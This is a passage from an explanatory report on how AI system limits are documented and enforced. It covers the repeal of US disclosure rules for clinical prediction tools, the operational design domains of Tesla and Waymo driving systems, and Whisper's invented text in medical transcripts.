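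| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Known risks, limitations, and inappropriate settings or uses | Missed 67% of cases at one hospital; seven false alarms for each case found |

A prediction can help or harm patients depending on what staff do with it, yet its role in the decision is easy to overlook. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss an appointment, so that the clinic could double-book the slot. The clinic double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. It could instead have used the predictions to offer those patients a reminder or a lift. An entry reading only "predicts missed appointments" would not distinguish between these uses.

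According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the description had to be in plain language, and users could reach it "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A link to a separate page was therefore enough, and the statistics didn't have to appear beside every alert.

HTI-1 specified the fields but did not ensure that the answers were useful. A developer could fill in the known risks field with "may miss some cases." The last attribute in the table also mixed several kinds of limit, so a hospital that read "not for intensive care" might not know whether the model had failed there or had never been tried. Performance figures belonged to another group of attributes, and if the developer had no results from outside hospitals, the software could mark them as unavailable. That would still have been informative, because a buyer who sees that nobody has tested a sepsis model elsewhere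 knows what to ask next.

Developers had to supply the attributes only for predictive tools that came as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Developers of certified software also had to manage the risks of those tools. A start-up that sold a sepsis model directly to a hospital did not have to supply the attributes.

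### The repeal

ONC proposed removing these requirements in December 2025, less than a year after they took effect. It finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026 in the HTI-5 rule. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the main provisions take effect on 28 December 2026, so the old requirements apply until then.

*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that HTI-5 removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. The decision support criterion is among the seven. Developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date, or meet the certification requirements on risk management, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

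In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), ONC gave four main reasons:

1. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.
2. The expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 ONC had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had since found no research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate AI.
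3. The requirements applied to certified software but not to many companies selling similar tools, and ONC lacked the authority to cover them all.
4. Developers found the requirements burdensome and harmful to innovation.

ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. The complaints about clinicians' time and uneven coverage came from the EHR Association, which represents health-record vendors. In its statement on the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of ONC's changes but did not mention the attributes.

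Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that ONC had the wrong reader in mind, because the attributes are mainly for the staff who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. A nurse on a night shift has no reason to look up a model's training data, but a committee deciding whether to buy the model does. The American Hospital Association also opposed the removal, according to TechTarget.

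California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered ONC's reasons. Providers had told his office that they needed understandable information from vendors, and hospitals were struggling to check the tools they bought. He said ONC should improve the cards if some found them hard to use. He argued that a standard for certified software influences the whole industry, even if ONC cannot regulate every company, because nearly every hospital has such software. On innovation, he expected hospitals to adopt AI more widely if they had reason to trust it.

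### What the evidence supports

ONC's strongest claim is that clinicians seldom open the attributes during care, and independent research makes this plausible. Interviewees in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* warned that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is hard to reach or badly presented. They wanted it in the software and in presentations, workshops and e-learning, expressed in the statistical terms that clinicians learn in training. These findings support redesigning the disclosures at least as well as they support repealing the rule.

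The lack of public evidence is weaker proof than it seems, because nobody had to publish counts of how often users opened an attribute. ONC could have asked for those counts. Elsewhere in the same proposal, it cites vendors' test reports, including a count of 66 million medications reconciled by Epic's customers, to show that clinicians use a different feature. If ONC had obtained similar counts for the attributes and found them near zero, its case about clinicians would have been much stronger.

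Even those counts would have missed many of the readers opponents had in mind. A purchasing committee may receive the information in a vendor document months before anyone installs the software. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance at academic medical centres, says hospitals should require the attributes before they accept a clinical AI tool. It also says the rule led several major centres to adopt model cards as their format. This is evidence that governance teams wanted the documents, but it does not show that a document ever changed a decision to buy.

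The opponents' evidence has a similar gap. California began its inquiry more than two years before the attributes became mandatory, so its findings show that hospitals lacked information but not that the attributes supplied it. Bonta also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and others, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But people who join such a coalition probably care more about transparency than the average hospital manager, and rating information as important doesn't show that they read it.

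ONC had also judged the benefits very early. A hospital might take a year to choose a sepsis model, and researchers would need longer to find out whether the attributes helped it choose better. The lack of published results by December 2025 was therefore to be expected, whether or not the policy was working.

The government estimates the savings from the whole of HTI-5 at $1.55 billion in present value, or $108.1 million a year. That estimate doesn't separate the cost of writing the attributes, which a developer should mostly know already, from the cost of building screens and letting each hospital edit the entries.

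If HTI-1 had applied to the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2018, Epic might have entered its AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the attributes and marked the outside tests as unavailable. A careful committee would have seen that the only figures came from the developer, and might have run a local test before turning on the alerts. The attributes would not have shown that the model would miss two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan, because nobody knew that yet. After 2021, the committee could have asked why the entry for outside tests did not mention the Michigan study.

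On balance, the evidence supports relaxing the requirements for what clinicians see in the software, and perhaps letting hospitals edit it, but not abolishing the document. ONC could have required developers to publish one page per model and left hospitals to decide who should read it. That would have addressed much of the complaint about burden, though coverage would still have been uneven. The experiments described later on how readers respond to warnings are relevant to how much such a page could achieve.

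ONC had proposed to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. He defends keeping these criteria while dropping the AI disclosure rule. He argues that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, while a vendor's explanation of its AI can be left to the market and other regulators.

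But buyers cannot easily verify a prediction model either. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 hospitalisations a year, of which 70 involve sepsis, the same share as in Michigan. If the model catches a third of the cases, the hospital could use a year of records to estimate that its true sensitivity is between about 22% and 44%, which is enough to show that it misses most cases. But if only ten of the 70 patients belong to a particular group and the model catches three, its sensitivity for that group could be between 7% and 65%. The hospital would need results from a much larger test, which the vendor is better placed to run. Small hospitals' lack of bargaining power, which worried them about security, will also make those results harder to get.

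### What hospitals can still rely on

Some federal protection remains. The FDA still sets labelling rules for software that counts as a medical device, but Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools in health records fall outside its review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids providers to discriminate and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify any decision tool for patient care that uses race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. HTI-1 had made vendors of certified software disclose several of these inputs. Hospitals still have to make those efforts after 28 December, but they may have to ask vendors for the information.

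State law can also limit how a hospital uses a prediction. In early 2025 California's attorney general published advice on how existing state law applies to AI in healthcare. One possible violation it described was double-booking a patient because a system predicts that this "type of person" is more likely to miss an appointment. Such a limit applies regardless of the vendor's documentation, but a hospital can't learn from it how the system makes its prediction.

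The main replacement for the federal attributes is the Coalition for Health AI's voluntary "applied model card". Vendors use it to list a model's intended users and patients, its cautioned out-of-scope uses, and its known risks, as they did under HTI-1. According to the California Department of Justice, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, have used the card. A common template saves vendors from answering a different questionnaire for every customer and makes it easier for hospitals to compare products. But a vendor with poor results has the least reason to fill it in, and a hospital that receives a blank card, or none, cannot tell whether the vendor is hiding something or is disorganised.

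A large buyer can make disclosure a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 attributes into the contract and requiring them again with every update to the model. For a sepsis alert, the clause might read:

> Before installation and each update, the vendor will give the hospital all 31 source attributes listed in the 2024 federal rule and write "unknown" where it has no answer. For each performance figure, the vendor will state how it defined sepsis, which hours of the stay it included, and whether it measured performance per patient or per prediction. The hospital may test the model on its own records and publish the results. If the model detects fewer than half of sepsis cases in such a test, the hospital may turn it off and stop paying for it.

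The threshold of half is only an example. A hospital that already finds most cases quickly should set a higher one, since a weak alert would take up staff time and catch few patients the staff would have missed. The right to publish matters to hospitals too small to run a good test themselves, because they could use larger hospitals' results.

Once the alert is running, the hospital also has to keep its own records of how well it works. Nonalgorithmic advises recording which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse, and how long each review takes. A Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance shows why such records are useful. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

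As with the X-ray classifier, hospitals have to search separately for missed cases, because these produce no alert for staff to override. They can check the records of patients who turned out to have sepsis to see whether the model flagged them in time. A rural hospital with 70 sepsis cases a year could check all of them.

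## Driving automation and the conditions it is designed for

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which developers designed a driving system to work. It serves as an intended-use clause, and much of it can be precise enough for the car's own software to check. Developers define one because a car's surroundings change every few minutes, so the car can leave the conditions they tested without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital, by contrast, can keep a sepsis alert out of intensive care by leaving it switched off there.

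The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when an alert sounds. A level 4 system needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for. A level 5 system would have no such limits and could go wherever a person could drive.

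A buyer learns little from a vehicle's automation level alone. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that covers most of Phoenix can both be level 4.

### A sample domain

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups the conditions in a domain under three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (including traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The sample below groups the conditions the same way for an invented driverless shuttle that runs between a railway station and a hospital.

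| Group | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery: roads | The mapped 4 km route, including its traffic lights | Every other road |
| Scenery: temporary changes | Roadworks that staff have added to the map | All other roadworks; lanes closed by cones |
| Environment: weather | Rain up to 7.5 mm an hour; visibility of 150 m or more | Snow, ice, standing water |
| Environment: light | Daylight; night on lit streets | Night when the street lights have failed |
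| Dynamic: traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Crowds in the road; police directing traffic by hand |
| Dynamic: shuttle's speed | Up to 25 mph on a dry road and 20 mph on a wet one | Anything faster |

The domain also needs a rule for conditions that nobody listed, such as a herd of escaped cattle:

> The shuttle may not operate in any condition that this table does not permit.

The opposite default would permit everything the table doesn't exclude. That would keep the shuttle in service more often, but it would first encounter untested hazards, such as cattle, with passengers on board. The stricter default is safer, although it only works for conditions the software can recognise. For example, a camera may detect standing water but not show whether it is two centimetres deep or fifty.

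### Leaving the domain

The shuttle's software can check whether the shuttle is within its domain in several ways. It compares the shuttle's position with the map and estimates visibility from how far away the sensors can detect known objects such as lamp posts. It also gets forecasts from weather services and lists of closures from road authorities, and uses a classifier to look for cones and warning signs in the camera images.

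The position check is usually the most reliable. The classifier is the weakest, because its mistakes can disable the safeguard. If it fails to recognise a row of cones, the software cannot detect that the shuttle has left its domain, and the shuttle keeps driving as normal.

The right response at the edge of the domain depends on the level of automation. A level 2 system can warn the driver, switch itself off, or refuse to switch on. At level 3, the driver needs time to look up and understand the situation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. A car at 60 mph travels about 270 metres in that time, so the request to take over has to come well before the limit. That is easy if the limit is the end of a motorway, but much harder if it is a bank of fog. A developer whose system can cope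 with 100 metres of visibility might therefore set the limit at 200 metres.

A level 4 system can't rely on a driver to take over, so it must reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The shuttle might pull into a bus stop. If it can't reach one, it may have to stop in its lane, which could block an ambulance but is usually better than driving on without being able to see.

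### From the domain to test scenarios

Testers use the domain to decide what to test. They first describe a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps in front of the shuttle on a wet road". They then set a range for each part of it, using the domain's limits: speeds from 0 to 25 mph, rain from 0 to 7.5 mm an hour, and a pedestrian 5 to 50 metres away. Finally, they choose exact values and run the test in a simulator or on a track.

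Some values deserve more tests than others. If the shuttle travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a

Suppose the shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, but only 4 on a wet one. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), it needs about 16 metres to stop on the dry road and 21 on the wet one, so it would stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 18 metres ahead only if the road is dry. At 20 mph, the wet stopping distance falls to about 14 metres, which is why the sample domain has a lower speed limit for wet roads. Most tests should place the pedestrian near these stopping distances, because the outcome at 5 or 50 metres is obvious.

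Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to make the known unsafe scenarios safe and to reduce the number of unknown unsafe ones by finding them. The pedestrian at 18 metres on a wet road was an unknown unsafe scenario until someone did the calculation above, and the lower speed limit then made it safe.

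Testers find other unknown scenarios by varying conditions at random in a simulator, driving thousands of miles on public roads with a trained driver, or studying other companies' crashes, but nobody can count the ones that remain. By the 3/n rule from the X-ray example, a million miles without a failure supports only a claim of fewer than three failures per million miles on similar roads.

A developer can also remove unsafe scenarios by narrowing the domain. For example, excluding motorways removes every dangerous motorway scenario, known or unknown, provided that the vehicle stays off motorways.

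### Autopilot on roads outside its manual

Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, did not meet that condition. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part that keeps the car in its lane, was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. But drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the cameras could detect lane markings. The software could evidently distinguish some types of road, because from January 2016 it limited Autosteer's speed on residential roads and roads without a centre divider.

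In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had relied too heavily on the automation. During 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the system had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The highway had junctions, but Tesla had not designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path.

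In its 2017 report, the NTSB recommended that makers of level 2 systems add safeguards limiting use to the conditions the systems were designed for. Tesla did not do so. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions among the contributing causes. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, for having no way to check that manufacturers had such safeguards.

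Tesla told the NTSB that such limits don't apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable and stays responsible throughout. This is hard to reconcile with J3016, which assigns an operational design domain to every level from 1 to 4. Tesla's answer also depends on drivers paying attention. An attentive driver could have braked for either lorry, but the NTSB objected that the design let drivers stop paying attention. General Motors had meanwhile shown that enforcing such limits was practical. Its Super Cruise, also level 2, works only on highways that the company has mapped.

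Blocking Autopilot on roads it was not designed for would not have prevented every Autopilot death. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a concrete barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Autopilot was designed for freeways, so only better driver monitoring or better steering could have helped.

The manual could at least have explained the restriction and referred to a block:

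> Use Autosteer only on highways where all traffic enters and leaves by ramps. It may not brake for a vehicle crossing in front of you, and drivers have died when it did not. You cannot switch on Autosteer on other roads. If you reach a junction while it is on, take over immediately.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

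In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault in *Benavides v. Tesla* and attributed the rest to the driver, George McGee. The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

At the trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop people from using it elsewhere. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Both accounts can be true, and the jury seems to have accepted much of each, since it divided the fault. It is harder to say how much the lack of a block on using Autopilot elsewhere contributed, because jurors also heard about Tesla's marketing and its monitoring of drivers. McGee might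 have dropped his phone in any car, but he might not have bent down for it if he had been steering.

Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's limit of three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would cap punitive damages at about $128 million and reduce the total award to about $170 million, but if it is based on the full amount, the cap would be $387 million and the award would not change.

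### The regulator's investigations

NHTSA, which can order recalls, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent and added extra checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but drivers could still activate it there.

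The agency closed the investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash.

Since then, the agency has shifted much of its attention to Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also handles city streets but still needs a driver's supervision. Because the system is meant for most roads, its most important limits concern weather, visibility and particular situations rather than road type. A Xinhua report from October 2025, reposted as 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), describes two of the agency's investigations. The first began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and covered about 2.4 million cars. The second began a year later and covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports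 of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Such investigations are only preliminary evaluations, and drivers' complaints do not establish how often a system fails.

Tesla's driverless taxis have also drawn a complaint, a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October 2026 the agency agreed to review it, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The evidence is thin so far. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency counted four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

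Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that in November, federal filings revealed three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on. This doesn't mean the system caused the crashes, and redactions in the filings make it hard for outsiders to judge whether it did. The federal crash form includes a field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain, but Tesla has routinely had its answers withheld as confidential business information. Those answers would help show whether drivers still use these systems outside their limits.

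### A taxi service confined to a map

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has much more control over where its cars go than a company that sells cars to drivers. A passenger chooses a destination but cannot make the car leave the service area. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can change the limits for the whole fleet in a day without relying on drivers to read a manual.

California approves in advance the area where a company's automated vehicles may operate. To get a permit, a company must identify its operational design domain and describe commonly occurring conditions in which its vehicles could not operate, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). CBS News reported that until 21 November 2025, Waymo's permitted area was limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in Northern California, and was mainly the city of Los Angeles in Southern California. The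 DMV then approved a larger area. Waymo may serve a smaller area than its permit allows.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), dated August, is otherwise very broad. Apart from the map, its main entries are:

| Condition | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types suitable for taxis and deliveries, including freeways and rural roads |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Light | All times of day and night |
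| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except driverless trips with widespread snow or ice on the road |

If a Waymo car encounters conditions outside its limits, its system "is designed to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition". Waymo may also restrict operations at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The statement doesn't list these restrictions, though they determine what the cars do on a given day.

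A recent incident shows how much this leaves out. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to TTNews, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service there. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles, but none had to go to a garage.

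The speed of this response is a strong argument for letting a company adjust its own limits. If every change had needed a new permit, the cars might have kept driving on flood-prone roads for weeks. However, the August statement permits "all rain", in wording unchanged since March 2025. The general clause about restrictions makes this accurate, but a city official who read the statement would not learn that Waymo had already found a kind of rain its cars handled badly. The company could stay free to change its limits quickly and still publish each restriction within a few days.

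A car that stops can also block traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that heavy rain flooded parts of the city on 18 November 2026, and several Waymo cars that couldn't get through caused traffic jams. One blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, but it didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m. On 23 November, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company would stop rides before the Thanksgiving storms arrived. Pausing early costs Waymo some fares if the storm misses the city, but it keeps the taxis from blocking intersections.

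### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most persistent problem in 2026 was with freeway lanes closed for construction. The company had begun offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The limits then changed several times:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Change to the limits |
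|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Freeway restrictions again |
| 16 to 25 June | Waymo began a software update on 16 June | Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June |
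| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Another update, on 6 November, to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 to 17 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November | California banned driverless freeway trips; Waymo stopped them nationwide |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better detection of cones would not have been enough, because the second cause could lead a car to enter a closure it had recognised. The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

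By the spring, the closed lanes had become what ISO 21448 calls a known unsafe scenario. Waymo reopened freeways after an update that should have made the scenario safe, but the autumn incidents showed that the update had not been enough. The update of 6 November didn't solve the problem either. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones a few days later.

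The California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway trips "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active freeway closure near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt near Burlingame.

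The ban applied only in California, but Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them. Waymo would have found it hard to defend continuing those trips, because the spring incidents had begun in Phoenix and there was no obvious reason to expect its cars to recognise cones more easily in Austin.

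On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls that appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. "Recall" is a misleading word for the freeway remedy, which leaves the defect in the software and restricts where the cars can drive.

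Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if this is right, the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so like the X-ray classifier's overall score, it can hide a condition that the cars handle badly.

A statement of limits that reflected what Waymo had learned might read:

> Our driverless cars do not use freeways. In October and early November 2026 they entered closed freeway lanes in at least 11 incidents, despite a software update in June that we had expected to prevent this. We know of no collisions or injuries in these incidents. Cars with a trained specialist at the wheel may still use freeways for testing. We also suspend service when heavy rain is likely to flood the streets.

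The incident count still doesn't give a failure rate. Eleven incidents would be a much higher rate if the cars had correctly avoided 50 closures that autumn than if they had avoided 10,000. Waymo could calculate the rate from its records, and regulators should ask for it.

The DMV wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. Potter reports no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists, which lets it collect evidence without sending empty cars past road crews. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 300 closures without a mistake to support a claim that they enter fewer than 1% of closures. The closures should all be different, because the incidents suggest that when one car misreads a closure, the cars behind it may do the same. Five of the Phoenix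 incidents happened on a single day, and all seven of the Bay Area incidents in May also happened on a single day.

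## A speech-recognition model used in hospitals despite its warning

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI can't control how people use it. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but software companies built it into tools that write medical notes.

Hugging Face's *Whisper*, the card for the large-v3 version, combines OpenAI's original text with additions by Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model online. As of July 2024, it warned that transcripts may include "texts that are not actually spoken in the audio input", an error researchers call hallucination. OpenAI suspected that this happens because the model predicts the next word as well as transcribing the recording. The card also advised against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts",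 where inaccuracy can seriously affect the outcome.

The warning about invented text gives a likely cause, but the card has no figure for how often it happens, and the only condition it links to the problem is a language with little training data. Its main advice to deployers is to test the model thoroughly in their own setting. The phrase "decision-making contexts" is also easy to read narrowly. A hospital might treat writing up a consultation as clerical work, even though the next doctor may prescribe a drug based on the note.

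OpenAI did not expect the warning to keep people within the intended uses. It admitted in the card that nobody can restrict a model to those uses after its release.

### How often Whisper invents text

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the problem using recordings of 437 people telling stories or describing pictures. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into segments averaging ten seconds and ran each one through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text, unlike correctly transcribed words, usually changes between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

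| Speakers | Segments | With invented text in spring 2023 | Of these, still failing in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With aphasia | 5,335 | 92 (1.7%) | 9 |
| Without aphasia | 7,805 | 95 (1.2%) | 3 |
| All | 13,140 | 187 (1.4%) | 12 |

The true rate was probably higher, since the method misses any invented text that came out the same both times. The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some described violence, and others made up names, family relationships or illnesses, or thanked viewers as if the speaker were presenting a video. When one man said a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

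Pauses seem to be part of the cause. On average, segments from speakers with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for other speakers. The model was more likely to invent text in segments with a larger share of silence or background noise. Once the researchers accounted for that share, the number of words and the speakers' backgrounds, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant at the 5% level.

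The word error rate, the standard measure of transcription accuracy, hides this kind of failure. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A transcript of a 2,000-word consultation with 100 small errors has an error rate of 5%, and an invented ten-word sentence about a penicillin allergy would raise that only to 5.5%. Invented sentences are also harder to spot than small errors. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence may give no sign that anything is wrong.

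None of the five other companies' services that the researchers tried invented text on the 187 segments. This comparison was unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which it had failed. Much of the same team later ran 6,185 longer recordings, not selected in this way, through six services for *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of the recordings. The speaker had aphasia in 53 of the 56 confirmed cases, and this time the difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for pauses. But the transcripts date from October 2023, so the study doesn't show how the six services perform today.

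Whisper had improved by December 2023, when it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance explains little of that drop, because 125 of the segments had failed in both spring runs. Koenecke and colleagues credit an update from late November. However, a company that runs its own downloaded copy doesn't benefit until it installs the update.

### Seven million medical visits

Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press article, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a note-taking tool built on Whisper. Nabla, which makes the tool, estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Schellmann also co-authored both studies above, so the news report and the research are not fully independent.

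The people who spoke to the Associated Press had seen far more invented text than Koenecke and colleagues did. A researcher who studied public meetings found it in eight out of ten transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000. Most of this difference could come from the length of the recordings. If each ten-second segment has a 1.2% chance of containing invented text, the chance that a recording of n segments contains some is

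1 − 0.988ⁿ

That gives 52% for a ten-minute recording and 99% for an hour. These are rough estimates, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that long recordings behave like short ones. But they show that "about 1%" can mislead a doctor whose consultations last ten minutes.

Nabla deletes the recording of each visit, citing "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected in the same report that without the recording, nobody can check later whether a patient really mentioned an allergy, for example. Because a leaked recording could hurt a patient, the company could still delete most recordings within a few days but keep a random sample for checking, with the patients' consent.

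Nabla replied that it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model because of Whisper's known limits. It had built the model by training Whisper further on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. It also ran the 187 segments from the study through its model. Nabla said reviewers checked the transcripts in three passes and found no invented text.

This is good evidence that Nabla's model doesn't share those particular failures, but weak evidence about medical visits, because the segments were short interview clips on which a different model had failed. By the 3/n rule from the X-ray example, 187 clean results support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1.6%, which doesn't rule out a rate as high as Whisper's 1.4% across all the segments. A better test would use randomly chosen visits and keep the recordings.

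Nabla also requires clinicians to edit and approve each note. This check works best soon after the visit, when the doctor still remembers what the patient said. Burke and Schellmann do not describe any patient harmed by an invented passage, and they note that confidentiality makes the effects of such errors hard to trace.

### Changes since 2024

Later research has focused on the most obvious trigger, recordings in which nobody speaks. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that large-v3 produced text for 87% of such clips. They reduced this to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran, which made it slightly less accurate on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a modified version that cut invented text on such clips by over 80% without making speech recognition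 worse.

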